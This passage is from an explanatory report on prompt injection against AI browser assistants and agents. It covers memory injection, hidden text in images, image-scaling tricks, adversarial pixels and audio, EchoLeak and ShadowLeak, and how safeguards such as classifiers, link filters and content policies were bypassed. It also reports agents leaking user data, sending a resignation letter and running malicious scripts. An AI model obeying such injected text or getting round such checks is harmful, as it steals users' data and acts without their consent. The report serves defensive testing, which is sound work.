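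In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues at Princeton University (2025) measured the effects of corrupted stored context. They describe an agent's context as c = (p, d, k, h), where p is the user's request, d is outside data such as web pages, k is fixed knowledge such as the agent's basic instructions, and h is the stored history. An indirect prompt injection adds hostile text to d, while a memory injection adds it to h, so that the agent reads the text as part of its own record.

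The researchers tested two open-source web agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Browser-use chooses one step at a time from the request and its stored history. Agent-E writes a plan first and checks its progress against it, so the researchers inserted false steps into the plan instead of the history. They edited both agents' stored text directly and left the user's request and the web pages unchanged. The study therefore measures how harmful a corrupted record is, not how easily an attacker could corrupt one. The researchers suggest that an attacker could do so through poorly protected storage on the user's device or a compromised browser extension.

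For the main comparison, the researchers used 45 web tasks, such as finding a popular project on GitHub, and tried to make the agents send the user's name, date of birth and address to an outside site. Without defences, both agents did this in more than 80% of attempts, whether the hostile text came from a page or from the stored context. Adding safety instructions and marking page content as data made web page attacks succeed much less often, but worked much less well against corrupted stored context.

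The inserted text succeeded much more often when it was closely connected to the user's task. Against Browser-use, unrelated text succeeded in 19% of attempts, text on the same subject in 31%, and text that led from the task to the theft through a plausible intermediate step in 63%. Agent-E's separate plan gave it some protection, but the success rate still rose from 20.6% for text on the same subject to 46% for text with an intermediate step.

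In a separate test of Agent-E, the researchers ran 15 examples of each kind of attack five times each. False steps related to the task changed the agent's answers to opinion questions in 94.7% of attempts, but its answers to factual questions in only 18.7%. An agent can check a country's population against what it reads, but a question about the most influential product has no single answer to check against.

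These results give some independent support to Zenity's idea of intent collision, since hostile text worked best when it looked like a continuation of the user's task. They are not estimates for Comet or Claude, which use different models and safeguards. The study also found early signs that stronger reasoning models may resist better. Agent-E starts each session afresh, so its corrupted plan doesn't show that an attack can persist between sessions. For evidence of persistence, Patlan and colleagues cite their earlier work on ElizaOS, a cryptocurrency agent, where false entries in the shared history redirected payments in later conversations with other users.

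### Whether anyone can patch it

Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury said of PleaseFix, "This is not a bug we can patch away." CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that some vendors did issue fixes, while others argued that the behaviour was intended.

The two sides agree more than these statements suggest. Zenity's LABScon abstract describes the causes as "design choices, not vulnerabilities". According to Techlicious, OpenAI has written that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the company expects some attacks on AI browsers to persist. Neither side expects a model to always distinguish the user's wishes from a stranger's text. They disagree about whether the vendor should treat the resulting harm as a flaw in its product.

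The vendors reasonably describe the individual abilities as intended. People use these assistants because they can follow links, read email and act in several accounts, and removing those abilities would remove the product. But a user who asks the assistant to subscribe to a newsletter has not asked it to message every WhatsApp contact. The fact that an ability is intended doesn't settle whether the assistant should be able to use it at that moment without the user's approval.

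Developers and users can close particular paths, so Bargury's statement is also too broad if it means otherwise. Atlas's block on the purchase button held, its agent had no access to localhost, and Comet users can bar the agent from 1Password's website. These limits work even when the model has misunderstood the request. But each covers only the route its designer thought of, so Rufus could complete the order and a rewritten address could reach the local files.

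Zenity sells protection for AI agents, so it benefits commercially from the view that browser makers can't solve the problem alone. It announced $125 million in new funding the week of the conference. Its findings have some outside confirmation. Perplexity reproduced the file attack, OpenAI acknowledged the report on Atlas, and Google paid for the reports it received and patched the flaws. For the localhost attacks on Comet and Edge, the public evidence is still mainly Zenity's own account.

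## Images, screenshots and rendered answers

Many assistants work from screenshots and uploaded pictures as well as text, and a picture can carry instructions that appear nowhere in the page's text. The user sees the picture on a monitor, the text filter may get only the text around it, and the model gets a copy that software has often shrunk or converted. An attacker can use these differences to hide an instruction that only the model can read. In ClaudeBleed, LayerX exploited a related gap by altering what Claude saw on the page.

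### Faint text in a Comet screenshot

Perplexity's Comet lets users take a screenshot of a web page and ask questions about it. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, reports that Brave hid instructions in an image as faint light blue text on a yellow background. When the user took a screenshot and asked about it, Comet passed the hidden text to the model without separating it from the user's question. The text then directed the assistant to misuse its browser tools. Comet's code is not public, so Brave could not tell whether separate text-recognition software had extracted the words.

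The attacker didn't need to know anything about Comet's model, but the user had to take a screenshot of the attacker's image. A filter for page text would have missed the hidden words because they existed only as coloured pixels.

Brave demonstrated the attack on the released browser. It reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October 2025, gave notice the next day that it would publish, and did so on 21 October. Its post includes no reply from Perplexity and no mention of a fix.

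The same post shows that visible instructions can work too. Fellou, another AI browser, showed some resistance to hidden text but treated visible text as trusted input. It sent a page's content to the model as soon as the user asked it to open the page, so the attack worked even if the user never asked for a summary.

### Pictures that change when they shrink

AI products often shrink large images before sending them to the model. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes images that look harmless at full size but show written instructions once shrunk.

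The simplest way to shrink an image, called nearest neighbour, keeps some pixels and drops the rest. If it reduces a picture from 4,000 × 4,000 pixels to 1,000 × 1,000, it keeps one pixel in 16. An attacker who changes only those pixels controls the entire small picture and leaves about 94% of the large one untouched. Bicubic interpolation, a smoother method, calculates each new pixel from 16 old ones but gives some of them much more weight than others. Trail of Bits altered the most heavily weighted pixels in the dark areas of a picture. When the product shrank the picture, the dark background turned red, and black letters became readable against it.

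The attacker must know which method the product uses and which software library performs it, because libraries implement the same method differently. Trail of Bits worked this out by submitting test images, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and studying the distortions. This requires access to the product but not to the model's internal workings.

The attack worked on several released products, including Gemini's website, Google Assistant on an Android phone and the AI agent Genspark. The most serious result involved Gemini CLI, which runs Gemini from the command line. A user uploaded a picture, and Gemini sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address through Zapier. This theft also depended on Zapier's default configuration, which approved every tool call automatically. Trail of Bits describes no comparable theft for the other products.

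Users could not easily check what the model received. Gemini CLI showed no preview, and Vertex AI Studio, Google's website for developers, displayed the full-size picture rather than the shrunken one. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users the version the model receives. A preview would expose text that appears only after shrinking, but it would not help with faint text that users overlook. For this reason, the firm also wants products to ask users for confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive tool call. It doesn't report how the vendors responded or whether they fixed the problem.

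### VPI-Bench and instructions in plain sight

In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) tested instructions that anyone looking at the screen could read. They assumed that the user had delegated a task and was no longer watching. The benchmark has 306 cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email service. The attacker's instructions to the agent, such as to upload or delete a private file, appear in a pop-up, a chat message or an email.

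Two kinds of agent took part. Computer-use agents can control the whole computer and find their way around mainly from screenshots. Browser-use agents are limited to the browser and also read the page's code. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each attack had succeeded, and their verdicts matched human judgement in 95% of the cases the researchers checked. This table gives the attack success rates for four of the eight combinations, averaged over three runs:

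| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser use | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5, browser use | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |

Cao and colleagues credit Anthropic's built-in defences for the computer-use agents' lower rates. However, the two kinds of agent faced different cases, so their rates aren't directly comparable. Browser-use agents could also read the instructions as text in the page's code, so their high rates don't measure how vulnerable a model is to instructions in images.

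Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.7% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in 16.7% when the user asked only for a summary. Replying already involves writing and sending messages, so the attacker's request fitted the user's task more easily, as in Patlan and colleagues' tests.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models resist plainly written instructions much better, at least in the stricter September 2026 tests described next.

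### Supplying the start of the answer

A model may read text in a picture without obeying it, especially when the user has asked for something else. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) embedded instructions in ordinary photographs and hijacked the older GPT-4-turbo in up to 64% of attempts. But according to *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), the user made no competing request in those tests.

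Chen and colleagues asked their models a question about a document image and added one line of visible text at the top of the image. The line supplied the opening of the answer the attacker wanted, rather than an argument for a different task. The model could therefore follow the attacker's text and still answer the user's question.

In one set of 100 tests, the model could use a tool but had instructions to call it only if the user's request required it. An attack counted as successful only if the model called the attacker's chosen tool with exactly the right details. The researchers compared their method with pixel changes prepared on other models and with instructions written in the style of VPI-Bench:

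| Model | Best pixel attack | VPI-Bench style | Repeat-After-Me |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 9% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 18% | 85% |

In another set of tests, the models were given private details about an invented person and told not to reveal them. Repeat-After-Me extracted the chosen detail from these three models in 90% to 99% of attempts, while VPI-Bench-style instructions never did.

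The attacker doesn't need the model's internal data but does need to try many versions. A second model rewrote the line after each failure, for up to 50 rounds of 32 versions, or 1,600 attempts per attack. Without this rewriting, the method worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in only 6% of cases. A model that passes a test with a fixed set of pictures may therefore fail against an attacker who keeps revising them. An attacker who can't query the target can prepare pictures against another model. Those prepared against Claude Opus 4.7 made GPT-5.5 call the tool in 20% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 39%.

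These tests used commercial models but not the companies' browser assistants. The test closest to a real deployment used OpenClaw, an agent that people run themselves and can connect to chat services such as Discord. The attacker tried to make the agent overwrite files that it loads as trusted instructions each time it starts. In a simulation, hostile text alone never worked on GPT-5.5 and worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro in 32% of cases. Text combined with a picture worked in 90% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 100% on Gemini. One such combination then got a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini to download and run a malicious script.

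A tester who tried only text against GPT-5.5 would have recorded no successful attacks. The comparison doesn't include a result for the image alone, so it doesn't prove that the attack needs both text and image.

*Jailbreak in Pieces* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2023) had already paired a harmless-sounding typed request with an image that carried the harmful part. The attacker there was the user, trying to make the model break its safety rules, whereas OpenClaw's attacker was a stranger in the chat.

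### A harmless button with a hidden destination

A screenshot can also omit information that is in the page's code. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) made pop-ups that asked the agent to confirm it was human, sign in again or allow notifications. The pop-ups' text and images were not openly malicious, but their buttons led to dangerous destinations that appeared only in the page's code.

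The researchers combined ten websites, six pop-ups and three kinds of harm, which gave 180 pages for each of two agents. An attack counted as successful if the agent requested a harmful file, typed something into a fake sign-in form or granted a permission. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 92.0% of runs on the agent that saw only screenshots and 89.3% on the one that also received a list of the page's buttons and fields.

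They then tested defences against the standard pop-ups and then against an adaptive attack, in which a model reworded and restyled the pop-up in response to the defence. The adaptive attack succeeded in about 92% of runs on average. Most defences had hardly stopped the standard pop-ups, so adapting them could add little. Adaptation made the most difference against SnapGuard, a detector that examines the screenshot. On the screenshot agent, it raised the attack's success rate against SnapGuard from 24.3% to 78.3%.

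SnapGuard could not check the destination because it processed only the picture. It had caught most of the standard attack pages because they looked simple, but the attacker could change their appearance. The researchers also retrained another detector, WARD, on their own attack pages. The retrained detector stopped every standard attack but wrongly flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot agent and 76.7% for the other agent.

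To prepare these attacks, the attacker must know how the defence works and be able to try up to ten versions against it. The results come from laboratory tests of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on imitation websites. Each page was a still screenshot with a pop-up on top, so the agent had little else useful to click. This may partly explain the high success rates, and we can't infer from them how often Chrome's or Anthropic's assistant would press the same button.

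### Pixel changes optimised against a model

Some attackers change many of an image's pixels slightly until the model responds as they want. The image contains no readable instruction, and a person still sees an ordinary photograph.

In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) used this method to make shopping and booking agents choose the attacker's listing. Their framework, WebMirage, changes only the listing's picture. These agents choose what to click from a numbered list, and the attacker's listing might be number 3 on one page and number 7 on another. Earlier attacks trained the image to make the agent pick one fixed number, so they often failed when the page changed.

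WebMirage looks for a set of pixel changes, δ, that minimises the average of L(I, q, y). I is the screenshot with the altered picture in it, q is the user's request together with the numbered list, and y is the command that selects the attacker's listing on that page. L gets smaller as the model becomes more likely to produce y. The average covers many versions of the page, with the picture in different positions and beside different competitors. No colour value may change by more than 16/255, or about 6% of its range. WebMirage also uses an analysis of the agent's code to find which parts of the model's answer determine the click, and optimises only for those.

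Across 2,250 tasks, the agent clicked the attacker's listing an average of 91.9% of the time, compared with 17.4% for the best earlier method. In every task, the same agent had chosen a different listing when the picture was unaltered. With the SeeAct agent, 86.9% of attacks ended in a completed purchase, booking or choice of provider. The attack was weaker on home-service sites, where the pictures are often smaller.

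These are laboratory results. The attacker needs the agent's code and the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. The models were fairly small, openly available and mostly old. The researchers swapped the pictures in their own browser instead of uploading them to real sites. The headline figures also come from page layouts they had used when preparing the images. *MIRAGE* (2026), which studies similar attacks, also used open models for its main tests.

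There is much less evidence that optimised pixels work on commercial models whose weights are secret. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combined nearly invisible text with optimised pixels and reported better results than existing methods on several closed models. Chen and colleagues retested what appears to be the same method. On the three commercial models, it extracted private data in at most 1% of cases and triggered the right tool call in at most 10%. They also built a stronger pixel attack using three open models, but it never succeeded on any target.

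Chen and colleagues suspect that the tool calls failed because they require too exact an output. An image classifier with K categories can give only K answers, but a model with a vocabulary of N tokens (words or parts of words) can give N^L answers that are L tokens long, and a tool call has to match one of them exactly. Clicking on a listing requires a much shorter output, so the failed tool calls don't rule out a WebMirage-style attack on a commercial shopping agent.

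### Instructions in a recording

Sound can carry hidden instructions in a similar way. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered recordings so that a listener would hear slight, natural-sounding reverberation while the model received an instruction. The attacker controlled only the recording and didn't know what the user would ask about it. On 13 models with public weights, the average success rate ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on what the attacker wanted the model to do.

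The researchers then took clips that had worked on their own machines and sent them to three commercial voice agents from Microsoft Azure and Mistral AI. The clips made the agents misuse tools in 41% to 65% of attempts, for example by downloading a malicious file or emailing out the user's information. Two of the agents ran models closely related to ones with public weights. The third used a different language model but the same audio component, and the clips worked least often on it. The results therefore don't show that the attack would work on an unrelated voice assistant. The researchers reported the problem to both companies.

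This matters for browser assistants that process audio from videos or meetings, but the study did not test one. Checking a transcript might not reveal the instruction, because the model works directly from the sound and a separate transcription program may miss it.

### Answers that load images: EchoLeak

Models often write answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, links and images. Software called a renderer converts the notation into the formatted answer the user sees. If the answer includes the web address of an image, the browser usually fetches the image without a click. Private data in the address can therefore reach an attacker's server as soon as the answer appears, even if the model has no tool for opening links.

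Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, had leaked data in a similar way before. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw found in February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot collect information from the inbox and hide it in a link. The data leaked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Amazon fixed a related weakness in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer rendering links.

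In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak, a version for Copilot that needed no click. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's account. The attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. Following instructions in the email, Copilot put the most sensitive information it had into an image address, and the employee's software then fetched the image.

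Three safeguards should have prevented this. Microsoft had a classifier for detecting injected instructions, but it missed the email, which was worded like a request to its human recipient. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but only if they were written in the most common Markdown form. The last safeguard was a content security policy, a list of the addresses from which a page may load content. It blocked the attacker's server but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request, so the browser's request reached the attacker through Teams.

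The employee would have seen at most a broken image. The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the answer didn't identify the source of the problem.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers did not have to do anything. The details became public on 11 June under the number CVE-2025-32711. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on its customers.

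Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection to steal data from an AI system in real use. Rehberger's email theft through ChatGPT plugins seems to be an earlier example, although it required the victim to open a hostile page with ChatGPT.

### Why separate tests miss the leak

A text-only test examines the model's answer as a string of characters. In EchoLeak, the answer went to an employee who was entitled to see the information, and the address in it did nothing until software loaded it. A careful tester might notice that Copilot had followed instructions in a stranger's email, but the model would still pass a text-only test that defines harm as data leaving the company.

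A separate test of the renderer uses sample answers written by the tester. An image from an unknown server doesn't load and one from Microsoft does, as the policy intends. The sample answers contain no secrets, because the renderer has no access to the mailbox. A thorough tester might discover that the Teams service forwards requests, but on its own this looks like a minor flaw because there is nothing to steal.

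To detect the theft, a composition test has to run the model and the renderer together and record the network traffic as well as the answer.

Blocking images in the chat interface stops leaks through rendered images, but not through an agent's own web requests. In 2025 researchers demonstrated ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which browses the web and can connect to Gmail. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing the data. The agent made the request from OpenAI's servers, so the attack didn't need the chat interface to render anything, and monitoring software on the user's computer could miss the theft. The researchers reported the problem in June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August.

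## How a composition test is designed and run

A composition test runs the same attack on each part alone and on the connected system, then compares the results. Attacking only the connected system can reveal a leak like EchoLeak, but it doesn't prove that the connection caused it, because the assistant might leak just as much with every extension removed.

Suppose a team is testing a browser assistant together with an extension that stores the user's phone number and enters it in web forms when the user clicks the extension's button. This example and its counts are invented, but most of the steps come from published studies.

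### Components and what passes between them

The team first lists the browser, assistant, extension and model, with the version of each. The list also includes the settings, because they can change the result. For example, the forged click on claude.ai was more dangerous for users who let Claude act without asking.

The model's version is the hardest to determine, because a vendor can change the model on its servers without updating anything on the user's computer. Vendors also withdraw old versions. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) planned to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which earlier researchers had attacked. Anthropic withdrew the model first, so he could not directly compare his results with those of the earlier researchers.

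Next, the team maps which data and commands pass between the components, for example with Trail of Bits' trust zones. Page text enters the assistant's context. The assistant's clicks go to the page and may also reach the extension's button. The phone number goes from the extension into a form, then to whoever runs the website. For each transfer, the team writes down what the receiving component assumes about the sender. Here, the extension treats any click on its button as coming from the user. The team can then test whether text on a hostile page can lead the assistant to click the button and submit the form.

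### Where the attacker starts

The attacker might start with control of a web page, an email or an extension the user has already installed. The team has to choose one starting position and state it, because tests from different positions measure different things. In this example, the attacker controls only a web page, and the extension is not malicious. A malicious extension that sends instructions to the assistant, as in ClaudeBleed, would need a separate test.

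*MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attacker's position in detail. The researchers, from Northeastern University and the browser maker Mozilla, built a system that automatically searches for prompt injections against web agents. Their attacker can post comments and messages like any other user and can run a website, but can't change another site's server or the agent itself. While preparing the attack, the attacker can also run a copy of the agent and record the exchanges between it and its model.

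The exact placement of the hostile text also matters. In the researchers' tests, replies to existing forum posts worked best. New posts mostly failed because other posts soon buried them, so the agent never saw them. A tester who puts the text directly in front of the agent skips this obstacle and may overstate the risk.

### Harm as an observable event

The team defines harm as an event that a log can confirm, such as a planted phone number arriving at the team's test server. A definition like "the assistant behaves unsafely" leaves too much to judgement.

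The definition of a successful attack can greatly change the measured success rate. Syros and colleagues distinguish partial attacks, in which the agent adopts the attacker's goal, from end-to-end attacks, in which it also achieves that goal. When they tried to make an agent set up a feature that would report a code repository's activity to the attacker, it adopted the goal in four of five runs but never completed the long form. The success rate is 80% if partial attacks count and zero if only end-to-end attacks do. A language model judged the outcomes, and where possible the system also checked the website directly, for example to see whether a repository still existed. A person then verified all 44 end-to-end attacks the system found.

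The team should also run the user's ordinary task without an attack, to check that the assistant can do it. In Saban's tests, GPT-4o appeared to fall for an attack that told it to stop working, but it could not have finished the task anyway. An assistant that can't operate a form will also never leak data through one, which makes it look safer than it is.

### Marked dummy data

Marked dummy data is invented information containing a value that appears nowhere else in the test. If the value turns up on the attacker's server, the team knows that it leaked. Saban used fake employee numbers and web addresses ending in .test, which is reserved for testing and can't belong to a real website. His software looked for these markers in what the agent typed and in the addresses it opened.

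Detectors need to match markers carefully. In one of Saban's runs, Claude Sonnet 4 typed the format of an employee number with the letter X in place of the digits. It had partly followed the attacker's text but leaked nothing, and a detector that checked only the format would have counted this as a theft. A detector can also miss a real theft, because an assistant can encode a number, split it up or describe it in words.

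In the example, the team stores one phone number in the extension and a different one on an account page where the user is signed in, so the number that arrives shows which source it came from. The team changes both numbers for every run so that a late arrival isn't attributed to the wrong run. It records arrivals at the test server as well as traffic leaving the browser, because some assistants make web requests from the vendor's servers rather than the browser, as ChatGPT did in ShadowLeak.

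### Closed accounts and networks

The accounts in a test should belong to invented people with no real contacts, and the websites should be copies that the team controls. Syros and colleagues used The Zoo, a set of imitation websites on one closed network. It includes a marketplace, a forum, a code-hosting service and a database tool, and an agent can move between them as it would on the real web. The researchers tested whether text on the marketplace could make the agent delete a table from the database, and it did in two of five runs.

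After each run, the team restores the sites and accounts to their original state and clears the assistant's memory and the browsing history. Otherwise one run can affect the next. Saban at first counted two successful attacks in 158 runs, but both involved a banking task in which the correct balance had changed during the experiment. After excluding that task, he counted none in the remaining 140 runs.

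A commercial assistant can't run on a fully closed network because its model is on the vendor's servers. The team therefore allows traffic only to those servers and the team's own, and checks from inside the test machine that everything else is blocked before starting. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into three real organisations' systems during tests. This happened because a misconfiguration had left the models with internet access, which they had been told they didn't have.

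Imitation websites make a test safer but less realistic. In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave an agent the same harmful requests on imitation and real sites. The agent clearly refused in 53.3% of runs on imitation sites and 10% on real ones. It completed the harmful task in 33.3% of runs on imitation sites but 3.3% on real ones, because the real pages were harder to operate. The imitations therefore made the agent look both more willing to refuse and more capable of doing harm than it was on real sites.

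### Comparing the parts with the whole

The team now runs the attack 100 times in each of three arrangements. To test the assistant alone, it removes the extension and keeps the hostile page and the user's request the same. To test the extension alone, it removes the assistant and has a script open the page and scroll through it as a reader would. Finally it runs the two together. The invented results are:

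| Arrangement | Runs | Planted number reached the test server |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone | 100 | 2 |
| Extension alone | 100 | 0 |
| Assistant and extension together | 100 | 18 |

The assistant alone leaked twice, both times by finding the number on the account page. If connecting the parts made no difference, the whole should leak about as often as at least one of the parts does:

1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0) = 0.02, or 2%

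The whole leaked in 18% of runs, so the excess due to composition is 18 − 2 = 16 percentage points.

Chance could account for some of this. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary if the team repeated the experiment, is:

√(0.18 × 0.82 / 100 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 100) ≈ 0.041

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives an excess of 8 to 24 points. The formula is only approximate for a count as low as two, but a method better suited to small counts gives 8 to 25. Since the whole range is above zero, the team can reasonably conclude that the combination is more dangerous than its parts.

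The extension's measured leak rate of zero is also uncertain, because no leaks in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. At 3.6%, the expected leak rate for the combined system would be about 5.5%, and the excess would shrink to about 12 percentage points.

The team can also use the markers to check its explanation of the path. If, for example, 15 of the 18 numbers that arrived were the ones stored in the extension, those 15 could not have leaked from the assistant alone, which supports the explanation. The team also runs the combined system on a harmless version of the page. If the number still arrives, the two products have a privacy fault even without an attacker.

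These calculations assume the runs are independent. If the team wrote ten hostile pages and used each one ten times, two of the pages might account for all 18 leaks. The team would have good evidence about those two pages but little about hostile pages in general, so it should report the results for each page and calculate the uncertainty across pages. It should also alternate between the three arrangements instead of finishing one before starting the next. Otherwise, if the vendor changed the model halfway through, the team could mistake the effect of that change for an effect of the extension.

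Chiang and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on the parts of a single web agent. They sent GPT-4o ten harmful requests, three times each, in each of several arrangements. The bare model refused every time. Adding only instructions for acting step by step changed nothing. On its own, placing the user's goal in the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) led to a harmful plan in 2 of 30 runs. With both changes, the model produced a harmful plan in 8 of 30 runs. The complete agent, which could also see web pages and its own earlier actions, carried out the harmful request in 10 of 30 runs.

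The formula above gives an excess of 20 points from combining the first two changes, with an interval from about 2 to 38. The true uncertainty is probably greater because three attempts at the same request are not independent. The study also covers an older model and users who ask for something harmful, so it doesn't measure how often a hostile page would succeed. It does show how two changes that do little or nothing separately can have a larger effect together.

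It also shows a difficulty with testing parts alone. A bare model can't click anything, so the researchers had to count its harmful plans and compare them with the agent's harmful actions. The comparison is fairer when both setups can cause the same event, as in the phone number example.

### Attacks written by hand

Hand-written attacks take few resources to produce and are easy to understand and repeat. Saban, who works at the AI-testing company Patronus AI and the University of California, Berkeley, wrote 56 attack templates from descriptions in earlier papers. None of them worked in 140 multi-step runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which puts the true success rate for attacks like these below about 2.6%.

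Earlier papers had reported success rates of 42% to 98%. Saban thinks his results differ mainly because the earlier attacks used software-optimised wording, which his versions only approximated. But his models were also newer, and in Anthropic's browser tests, successful attacks fell steeply from one model generation to the next. His comparison can't separate the two explanations. Repeating the earlier work to settle the matter would be difficult, because in four of the six papers he checked, the main target model was no longer available and the researchers had not released their optimised text.

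### Attacks that a model revises

Testers can use a language model to rewrite an attack each time the attack fails. In Syros and colleagues' system, the agent first does the user's task on unaltered sites while the software records which parts of each page it reads. The software ranks the places where an ordinary user could add text, puts a harmless placeholder in the best one, and runs the task again to see where the placeholder appears in the model's context. A language model then drafts hostile text for that position. The software tries each draft on the agent's model for a single step, then runs the full task with the most promising one.

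If the attack fails, another model examines the record of the run to find out why. The system then moves the hostile text to a different place on the page if it never reached the agent's context, or changes the wording if the agent read it and ignored it.

Attacks found this way succeeded 86.7% of the time in 10 runs on each of three sites, compared with 20% for a fixed template from an earlier benchmark. The gap probably overstates the advantage, because the researchers chose goals for which their system had already found a working attack. The agents were also open-source programs without dedicated defences against prompt injection.

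Saban also tried an automated attacker, on a budget of $25. It added random text to his templates and was supposed to keep whatever worked best. He allowed five attempts for each combination of task and template, and it never succeeded in 100 runs. He describes this as a reinforcement-learning baseline, but the attacker's only feedback was whether an attempt had succeeded. Since none did, it had nothing to improve on and was in effect guessing at random. The result is therefore weak evidence about how an attacker that can learn from failures would perform.

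### OpenAI's trained attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) describes an attacker trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. This method suits long attacks, where nobody can tell until the end whether the harm will occur.

The attacker is a language model that drafts a prompt injection and sends it to a simulator. The simulator simulates the Atlas agent's response and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise the draft and try again several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI hopes that access to the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders don't have, will help it find attacks before they do.

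In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker put a hostile email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked Atlas to draft an out-of-office reply, Atlas came across the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. According to OpenAI, the attacker could direct harmful tasks that took tens or hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that the company's human red team had not.

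OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against these attacks, strengthened the surrounding safeguards and released the update to all Atlas users. It didn't publish attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the training helped. It also didn't report how closely the simulator matched the real agent. The attacker tested the agent through complete tasks, but OpenAI doesn't describe testing the parts separately for comparison or testing the agent with other companies' extensions.

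### The in-browser fuzzer

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs to find those that make it fail. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (Cohen, October 2025) applied the method to browser assistants. The fuzzer runs inside a real browser, so the assistant receives each page with its scripts and hidden elements intact.

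The fuzzer opens a hostile page in a new tab, starts the assistant and monitors a planted link or button that the assistant has no legitimate reason to click. A click counts as a successful attack. In 30% of rounds, the fuzzer uses one of its 248 starting templates at random. In the rest, a language model rewrites a template based on the five most recent results.

According to the paper's abstract, every browser and extension tested blocked simple attacks, but by the tenth round even the best failed in 58% to 74% of cases. The abstract also gives attack success rates of 73% for page summaries and 71% for questions about a page.

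The paper gives little reason to treat these figures as measurements of real products. In the body of the paper, Cohen calls the table with the 58–74% range "illustrative" and its values "projected", doesn't name the products, and writes that his test agent was "an in-house simulation". For the figures on summaries and questions, the paper has a table of risk ratings but no table of results. A false summary also involves no click, so the fuzzer's detector would miss it. Cohen acknowledges that subtler harms like this would need another detection method.

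The paper's formula doesn't match its table either. Cohen gives the chance of evading a defence by round i as 1 − e^(−0.23i), which is about 50% by the third round and 90% by the tenth. The table's highest figures for the six products in those rounds are 8% and 74%.

Cohen doesn't name his employer in the paper, but the fuzzer is part of BrowserTotal, a testing platform from the browser-security company Seraphic, and an example email in the paper uses a domain with Seraphic's name. Seraphic benefits commercially if customers believe that AI browsers can't protect themselves.

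The method is still useful because it tests in a real browser and defines harm as an event that software can detect. To turn it into a composition test, a team would have to add a second component and run the same pages with and without that component.

### Retesting after a fix

When a vendor releases a fix, the team repeats the original attack and then tries variations on it, as Zenity did with Comet. Cohen did the same with simple test agents. After he added a rule to ignore commands in one format, the fuzzer got around it by using another.

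The team should withhold some attacks from the vendor. If the vendor trains its model on every attack in the report, the model may learn to resist those examples but remain vulnerable to new ones. The team also repeats the ordinary tasks after a fix, because a fix that stops the assistant from filling in any form would prevent the leak by removing a feature.

Suppose the count in the example falls from 18 to zero in 100 runs. The fix has clearly helped, but a true rate of up to 3.6% is still possible. The team can be more certain if the vendor has removed the path itself, for instance by making the extension accept only clicks that the browser confirms came from a person. The team can then check that rule directly instead of estimating a rate.

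### What the tests miss

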